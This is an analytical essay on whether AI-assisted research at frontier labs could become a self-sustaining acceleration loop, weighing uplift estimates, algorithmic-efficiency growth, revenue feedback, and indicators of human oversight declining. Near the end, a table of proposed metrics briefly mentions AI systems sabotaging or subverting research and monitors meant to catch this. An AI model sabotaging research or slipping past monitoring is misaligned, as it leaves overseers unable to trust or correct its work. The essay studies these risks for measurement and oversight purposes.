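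To see how large the response has been, they went back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code. At that time, nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in March 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is:

u = ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

Each point therefore added about 9%, well short of 15%. Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56, so better AI offset only a little over half of the growing difficulty of research.

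The shortfall is larger than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because the percentages compound. To reach the threshold over 16 points, researchers would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive. Anthropic's staff did report a 12-fold gain in October, but for a stronger internal model, and the required gain grows with every extra point. At 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have been 22-fold.

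The calculation also pairs two models. Staff reported the fourfold uplift for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored perhaps four points higher than Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's index. Spread over 20 points, a fourfold uplift is only 7% per point.

### How easily the result changes

The variations below are calculated from the published formula and are not results from Cunningham and colleagues. If the true uplift was 1.6, as Ryan Greenblatt estimated, instead of 4, each point added about 3% and the loop's strength was only 0.19.

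The growth of algorithmic efficiency matters just as much. The estimate that it triples each year comes from a study of pre-training alone. Two other estimates, of 3.5-fold and tenfold growth a year, cover the whole process of building a model. Gundlach and colleagues' work implies only 1.5-fold growth at small scale. The table holds the growth of research effort at threefold.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Gain needed per ECI point | Loop strength at 4x uplift | Loop strength at 1.6x uplift |
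|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.18 | 0.40 |

If growth is tenfold, the fourfold uplift is large enough that the loop is already sustaining itself. The main conclusion therefore depends on the growth rate, and published estimates of that rate range from 1.5-fold to tenfold.

The ECI gives some reason to doubt the highest figure. Its trend line rises by 14 points a year, and a tenfold increase in efficiency and training compute combined adds 15 points, so together they must have grown about 8.6-fold a year. If efficiency tripled, training compute grew almost threefold, which is plausible. If efficiency grew tenfold, training compute must have shrunk slightly, which seems unlikely but not absurd, since the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs.

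Tenfold growth in efficiency also helps only if research effort didn't grow faster too. This is doubtful because the growth rate used for effort excludes AI agents, and OpenAI's use of them has soared. If effort had also grown tenfold, the return would again be 1 and the threshold 15%. If effort had grown sixfold while efficiency only tripled, the threshold would be 25%.

The method based on spending makes the threshold look harder to reach. If gaining one ECI point is equivalent to giving agents 30% more computing power, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on agents to get a response of 15%. If it is equivalent to only 15% more, even spending the entire budget on agents would produce a response just under 15%.

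### What a fourfold uplift leaves out

Uplift measures only what people produce, but research effort also includes experiments, which need chips. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold uplift multiplies research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, and the gain per point falls from 9% to 3%. Using 4 for all research effort would therefore overstate the strength of the feedback loop even if every respondent had judged their own output perfectly, and METR's studies suggest that they didn't.

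The average over 16 points understates the contribution of recent models because it gives early models equal weight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could hardly speed up a research team, while its successors could take over whole tasks. The table below uses the staff polls to separate rough stages. Some of its point gains are estimates from trend lines, and it mixes Epoch AI's index with Anthropic's.

| From | To | Points gained | Reported uplift | Gain per point |
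|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 1 to 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | about 8 | 2 to 4 | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.4 | 4 to about 6 | 17% |

If the figures are taken literally, the response nearly tripled and crossed the 15% threshold in the summer of 2026. The last row is very unreliable, though. The uncertainty in each model's score is larger than the 2.4 points between them, and the uplift comes from informal polls. Staff may also have become better at using agents, which would raise the uplift without any change in the model. Giving labour a third of the weight lowers the last figure to about 6%. Still, Cunningham and colleagues also think the response is probably increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

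### Crossing the threshold slowly

Progress can look ordinary for a long time after the loop strength rises slightly above 1, and a company that hires people and buys chips can make fast progress with a loop strength below 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) independently reaches a very similar threshold, using a model that includes the delay before an improvement produces a more capable research tool.

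In Burtsev's model, the effect of an extra improvement can grow no faster than ln(loop strength) / delay. If the loop strength is 1.18, as in the tenfold row, and a new generation of models takes six months, the lead from one lucky discovery would need at least two years to double. More researchers and chips could bring the company closer to the maximum growth rate, but only a shorter delay or a stronger loop could raise that maximum.

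Companies can also pass the threshold together even if none of them passes it alone. Suppose two companies each have a loop strength of 0.6, and each gets a boost of 0.5 from the other's improvements, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. The combined strength is 1.1, which is above the threshold. A calculation for only one company could leave out the boost from the other.

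The delay also affects how extreme an acceleration could become. Simple economic models can produce infinite capability in a finite time, because each round of improvement takes less time than the last, shrinking towards zero. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this is harder to achieve than recent models suggest, and that the time each round takes is pivotal. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but capability would never become infinite in a finite time.

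### The loop through revenue and investment

So far we have assumed a fixed number of chips. In practice, better models also bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, and this second feedback loop can run without any help from AI agents.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* considers a chip that costs $2 an hour to run but can do a knowledge worker's job. Such a chip might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. At $20, it would cover its own running costs and those of nine more chips. Competition between AI companies would probably push the price down long before chips did every office job, but the incentive to build more chips would still be huge.

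Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to include money. Companies can spend extra revenue on chips for larger training runs and for more experiments and agents. The published data are too sparse for a real estimate, but the earlier figures allow a rough illustration. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research spending, chip prices stay the same, and one ECI point raises a company's budget by 4%, then larger training runs add 0.26 to the loop strength and extra research computing adds 0.17. With the 0.56 from AI's help with research, the total is almost exactly 1. Without AI's help, the budget would have to rise by about 9% per point for the total to reach 1.

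AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled every year. The ECI has risen 14 points a year, so revenue has grown about 8% per point, twice the 4% needed. This doesn't show that the wider loop has passed 1, because revenue also grows when more customers discover existing models, and most of AI companies' spending is funded by investors. If the combined loop were far above 1, the ECI should have curved upward over the past two years, but it has risen in a straight line.

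The loop through the whole economy is weaker so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Difficulty building data centres can also hold back chip purchases. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

An acceleration through revenue would not be self-sustaining in the sense used here, since it needs a growing supply of chips.

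### Clark and Anthropic on automatable work

Disagreements about the loop's future are largely about which of the three factors will change. The most confident forecasts rely on the second, the response of research effort to better models. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a leading model could train its own successor with no human involvement at 30% by the end of 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. Around the same time, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he expected progress to speed up further.

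Clark's main reason is that AI research consists mostly of patient engineering. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart. If agents can do that engineering, he argues, AI can advance itself without being very creative, though more slowly. He points to a test in which agents fine-tune small open models. By April 2026, the best agents' models scored between 25% and 28%, compared with 51% for professional researchers' versions.

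Clark also doesn't expect full automation sooner because of creativity. He cites a team that used a Google model on about 700 open mathematical problems and got 13 solutions, only one of which the team considered interesting. Models have since produced results on famous problems. If full automation hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental flaw that people must fix.

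His forecast is about who does the research, so it could come true with the loop still below 1. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote, goes further and argues that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste, because people could spend their time on the small share of work that sets the direction while Claude did the rest. That would be a large gain, but if setting the direction makes up 5% of the work and only people can do it, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at 20 times. As a company approached the cap, each better model would add less to research effort, and the second factor would fall towards zero. For gains to keep compounding, models would also have to take over more and more of that 5%.

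Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which AI does much of the development while people still set directions and judge results. It considers a stall unlikely because none of its measures has levelled off yet, though it admits that they still could, or that chips and energy could run short.

### Eth and Davidson on full automation

In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson focus on the first factor, the return to research, and consider what would happen once AI could do all of the work. If algorithms became twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort would grow in proportion to efficiency, so the second and third factors would multiply to 1. Whether faster research sustained itself would then depend only on whether the return to research was above 1.

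They illustrate this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. A certain number of papers doubles the efficiency of the software, which doubles the number of researchers.

| Doubling | Papers needed if each doubling is 3 times as hard | Months | Papers needed if each is 1.5 times as hard | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

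Research gets harder in both cases, but because the workforce doubles each time, progress slows only if the difficulty more than doubles. In the second case, the doublings take no more than eight months in total, however many there are.

Their evidence comes from earlier work on algorithms. Epoch AI's central estimates of the return were 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for a type of logic problem. The image recognition estimate ranged from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson's range, which allows for a fixed number of chips, was 0.5 to 2. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the required gain per ECI point would be 31% at a return of 0.5 and 8% at a return of 2.

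Full automation could still be dangerous and bring rapid progress even if the return were below 1. If the return were 0.7 and AI software's power first doubled in a month, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software would become about 30 times as powerful in a little under a year before progress slowed substantially.

All this assumes that a shortage of experiments doesn't hold the AI researchers back. If it does, even a return somewhat above 1 could be too low for faster research to sustain itself.

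### Lambert and Naam on friction

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, expects the second factor to fall as companies add agents. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he agrees that models are becoming central to AI development but argues that friction will cancel much of the gain. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and some people can direct 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to propose similar solutions. Clark would reply that agents can manage other agents. That removes the need for a person to write every task, but it doesn't make the copies' ideas more varied.

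Lambert also doubts that agents are optimising for what makes a model better. An agent can reduce a model's prediction errors on a test, but users may not find the model more useful. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last few percent of performance without making the model worse at something else. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, from 2025, he gives an example from his own work, in which a small set of artificial instructions unexpectedly improved a model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score.

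The last source of friction he identifies is organisational. Companies let agents make local improvements that use less than $1 million of computing a day, but he doesn't expect them to hand over billions of dollars' worth, even if the agents would use it well.

Lambert predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential". This is hard to test with the ECI, because its straight-line trend already corresponds to exponential growth in compute and efficiency. In his 2025 essay, he also predicted no obvious acceleration. That prediction has held up for the public frontier, but less well inside Anthropic, where METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up.

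Naam also disputes the second factor, because he thinks agents can automate only short pieces of research. In his view, the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain an acceleration. The lower end of that range matches the calibration with a 1.6-fold uplift, where the loop strength is 0.19 and would have to grow about fivefold.

In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and people with strong forecasting records how likely the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, was to triple by 2029. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the forecasters' was 8%. Most of the increase in uplift that researchers have reported came after this survey.

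## What would show that the human bottleneck is lifting

The human bottleneck in AI research is lifting if agents need less direction, correction and checking from people without their work getting worse. The change should appear first in how researchers spend their time, then in their company's output, and last in its models' scores.

### Six indicators, from early to late

| Indicator | What it measures | Latest reading | What change would count | How it could mislead |
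|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions on tasks of a fixed length | How often agents need help | More than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI, early 2026 | A steady fall with no drop in the success rate | People stop watching, or give agents easier tasks |
| Length of work accepted without human reading | How far people trust agents | No public figure for leading AI companies; no person reviewed 32% of pull requests at one business software company | Longer work goes unread and audits find no more errors | Managers lower their standards |
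| Agent results that survive independent checking | Whether the work is good | Expert reviewers rejected both papers in the 2026 test on unpublished questions | Experts accept most results on questions without a score | Companies show only the successes |
| Share of research compute running internal agents | What agents are worth to a company | Up 100-fold in six months at OpenAI | The share grows large and stays there | Agents waste computing power |
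| Finished results per unit of activity | How much activity becomes progress | 17.3 times the code but 1.3 times the releases on GitHub | Results grow as fast as activity | The definition of "finished" loosens |
| Capability slope after allowing for compute growth | Whether research itself is faster | About 14 ECI points a year at the public frontier, before any allowance | A steeper slope across several record models | People find a better method |

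Task length can be a misleading sign that the bottleneck is lifting, because agents can already finish very long projects when the results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes software projects of this kind that would take people months or years. If nobody reads a month's worth of code because it passes thorough tests, the tests have replaced human review. A day in which agents decided which experiments to run, and nobody reviewed their decisions, would be better evidence that they can do without people's judgement.

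### More chips or lower standards

A company could move several of these indicators by buying chips or by checking less, without any improvement in its agents.

| Indicator | Would more chips alone move it? | Would laxer review alone move it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | Hardly | Yes |
| Unread work | Hardly | Yes |
| Results that survive independent checking | The number, more than the success rate | No |
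| Agents' share of compute | Yes, if agents get most of the new chips | Yes, because each person could run more agents |
| Finished results per unit of activity | Possibly, if results were waiting for experiments | Yes, unless the company counts only work that holds up |
| Slope after allowing for compute | Not if the allowance covers experiments as well as training | Unlikely |

The most specific sign that agents have gained the skill people now supply would be agents checking open-ended work on their own. A fall in human interventions is nearly as informative if someone also measures errors in the finished work. Suppose the share of six-hour tasks in which people intervene falls from 50% to 20%, and outside auditors examine a random sample of tasks from before and after. If they find serious errors in 5% of both samples, the agents have probably improved. If errors have risen from 5% to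 10%, people have stopped catching some of the mistakes. The auditors would need about 435 tasks from each period to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that rise.

### Spending on agents and what it buys

The share of OpenAI's research compute running internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months, which is a doubling about every four weeks. OpenAI did not say what the share was, but it must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. By July it could have reached 10% from a start of 0.1%, or only 1% from a start of 0.01%.

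Cunningham and colleagues take the rise as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research, though they assume that agents still receive a small part of research spending. By their more favourable estimate, agents would need about half the research budget for the feedback loop to sustain itself. If computing makes up two thirds of that budget, this is roughly three quarters of research compute. The size of agents' share is therefore a more useful indicator than its growth.

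Individual researchers' spending on agents rose in steps. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's use of agents. It shows almost nothing in February, about $150 a day by June, little change into July, and then a rise to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that the last rise came after staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. A better model would give researchers a reason to run more agents. But OpenAI (2026) values this use at the prices customers pay, so switching to a more expensive model would raise the figure even if the agents did no more work.

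Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the computing power a company gives to experiments designed mainly by AI with what it gives to experiments designed mainly by people. This would be a better measure of the human bottleneck than the total computing power agents use, because an agent can use a lot on routine code while a person makes every decision. Managers who gave agents thousands of chips for experiments the agents chose themselves would be trusting the agents' research taste.

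Finished results are harder to count than dollars, but customers can check some of them. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) says that the company's Terra model matches GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price, and credits improvements throughout its models and the systems that run them. Customers benefit from the lower price, but it could partly reflect cheaper chips or a smaller profit margin, and it doesn't show whether people or agents found the savings. A company could provide better evidence by counting the improvements that entered its main training runs and were still in use six months later, then dividing by the hours its agents had worked.

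### How long a doubled pace would take to show

If the ECI had been rising by 15 points a year and the pace doubled to 30, it would pull ahead of the old trend by 1.25 points a month. After three months the gap would be 3.75 points, less than the 5.8 points by which Claude Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's old trend line.

A single jump also leaves later models above the old line, so an analyst would have to measure the slope using only the new models. Suppose a record model appears every two months, starting on the day the pace changes, and scores scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of 2 points.

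| Record models | Months since the change | Gap from the old trend | 95% margin of error on the new slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 points | ±33 points a year |
| 3 | 4 | 5 points | ±17 |
| 4 | 6 | 7.5 points | ±11 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 points | ±7 |
| 6 | 10 | 12.5 points | ±6 |

To tell a slope of 30 from a slope of 15, an analyst needs a margin of error below 15, which takes four record-setting models and six months. Even then, the analyst would miss the change about one time in five. More scatter in the data would make the wait longer.

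If the methods in a new model are typically six months old when it comes out, the public would need about a year to recognise a doubling in the pace of research. The model's developer could recognise it sooner, because it can score models before release.

The analyst would then have to allow for growth in computing power. A tenfold increase in training compute and algorithmic efficiency combined adds about 15 ECI points, so a slope of 30 points a year requires a hundredfold increase every year instead of a tenfold one. If efficiency had been tripling each year and compute growth rose from 3.3-fold to tenfold a year, the additional compute would account for about 7 of the 15 extra points a year. Efficiency would have to grow tenfold a year instead of threefold to account for the rest.

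Efficiency could also grow faster because the company used more chips to run more experiments, so an analyst needs figures for experiment compute as well as training compute. Such figures are scarce, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates of training compute for models since 2024 are uncertain.

### What became of Todd's five signs

In spring 2026, Todd listed five things to watch over the following three months. The two about capability gave little evidence of acceleration. One was Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon, which was about half the six hours he expected. The other was whether the next one or two big models would score above Epoch AI's ECI trend. Claude Fable 5 in June and GPT-6 Astra in September both set records, but each was within a point of the trend.

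Todd also wanted better estimates of uplift. METR produced some, but they still differ. Its survey suggested a smaller gain than its later assessment of Anthropic did.

The remaining signs, revenue and the price of computing, couldn't have shown whether people were still the bottleneck. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Much of that rise came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year and becoming a larger part of the total. Computing prices had risen by 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. Todd reasoned that more capable AI workers would make each chip more valuable. But a popular coding product would also make chips more valuable, even if people still directed every experiment at the company that made it.

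The 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic did not show up in public capability scores. Those scores were accurate about the public frontier, but they were unsuitable for detecting an early change inside one company.

### What companies could publish

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, most of which companies would have to collect themselves.

| Source of the data | Proposed metrics |
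|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; whether monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly reductions in the compute needed for a given capability |
| Staff surveys | Reported use and productivity gains; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI work at each level of review; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
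| Company records | Number of researchers and their performance; division of computing power; computing's share of research spending; actions AI may take with or without approval |

How researchers spend their time is the most direct evidence about the human bottleneck. To measure this, Chan and colleagues suggest software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen. If people spend less time writing code and more time directing agents and reviewing the agents' work, the company has automated more research but may still be waiting for people. If review time then falls too, without a rise in defects, the bottleneck is probably lifting.

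Permission lists are easier to collect, but a rule requiring human approval shows little if people approve everything. The number of researchers could also mislead, because a company might hire more of them as automation advances. While some step still needs a person, that person's work becomes more valuable as agents speed up everything else.

Most of these metrics record automation that has already happened, and Chan and colleagues warn that the most important step might barely change them. Amdahl's law shows why. If agents do their share of the work instantly, raising that share from 20% to 25% increases the maximum speed-up from 1.25 times to 1.33 times. Raising it from 90% to 95% adds the same five points to the metric but doubles the maximum from 10 times to 20 times, and removing the last human task could have an even larger effect.

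Cunningham and colleagues want data to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. Their biggest unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and agents, and how much models contribute to research. To help measure the models' contribution, a company could publish the share of its technical advances that AI produced. It would need a rule for dividing the credit, since Anthropic found that apparent AI discoveries often looked different once it knew the full history.

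They also want to know how well labour can replace experiments. The best test would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, possibly using agents as the extra labour, but this would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Managers' estimates might not be accurate enough for this to work. In the formula for research effort with equal weights, doubling labour raises effort by 33% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, so a manager would have to guess within a few percentage points to tell the two cases apart. Asking about ten times as many researchers would separate them better, because effort would be 1.8 times as large in the first case and 4.3 times as large in the second. But few managers have run a team that suddenly became ten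 times larger.

### Why new data may not settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues warn that even good data may not settle whether AI research will accelerate. Their report came from a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off. Both groups could explain away evidence against their view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, sceptics could see a basic limit on the models' intelligence, while people who expected rapid progress could blame the software connecting the models to the computer.

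The early indicators don't show which of these views is right, because people could intervene less often and agents could use more computing power before either runaway progress or a plateau. Participants also described an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress could then be very fast while people remained essential. Recording which tasks researchers take up after agents take over their old ones would help to test this possibility.

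One difficulty is that the most informative tasks come last. Toner and colleagues divide research work into levels, from engineering through conducting experiments and proposing ideas to setting strategy. There may be little evidence about AI's ability to set strategy until shortly before full automation. They suggest tracking how long AI takes to master each lower level, which would give some indication of when it might reach the highest. But progress on the lower levels is a poor guide if judgement is harder to train than coding.

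People can say how they would interpret a result before it arrives. METR (2025) tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot with eight AI experts and ten "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. They were asked to predict future acceleration and its effects on society, given various hypothetical results from AI evaluations. If two forecasters would respond differently to the same result, they disagree about what the evidence means, and collecting more of it might not resolve the disagreement.

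The experts' median forecast gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the superforecasters' gave 8%. The difference could easily be chance, because with so few people each median depends on the two middle answers. A tripling is also more extreme than a doubling. If the ECI keeps the same relationship to effective compute, its growth would rise from 15 points a year to 45, putting it 7.5 points above the old trend after three months. An acceleration of the size METR later estimated at Anthropic would not count as a tripling.

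### Who could check the figures

Outsiders can check the late indicators better than the early ones. Epoch AI can score public models without a company's permission, and researchers can estimate staff numbers and spending from public sources. Only the companies have records of how often people intervene, how much work goes unread and how much computing power agents use.

Companies have reasons to report these figures selectively. Chan and colleagues think a company might understate automation because it fears government intervention, and Toner and colleagues think companies may choose figures that attract investors. A company could have both motives, so its figures may not be consistently too high or too low.

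METR's work at Anthropic shows that an independent organisation can examine unreleased models and internal records, although the public has to rely on METR's judgement because of the redactions. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect data by a common method, which would also make the figures easier to compare. Governments could collect commercially sensitive data in confidence and, if necessary, publish only totals for the industry.

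Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose placing staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, inside the leading AI companies. Their report from the think tank Institute for Progress, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, notes that US law requires almost no public disclosure of how far companies have automated their research. They want companies to publish this data voluntarily, and would reserve legal requirements for matters such as risk management and safety incidents. Toner and colleagues think strict requirements could give company lawyers more control over what staff now share informally with government.

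Anyone checking the early indicators would need to choose which tasks to examine and see failures as well as successes. OpenAI's published intervention rate, for example, covers only tasks that succeeded. If agents began to fail on tasks that people used to help them finish, those tasks would drop out of the figure, and the rate would fall even though the agents had not improved.
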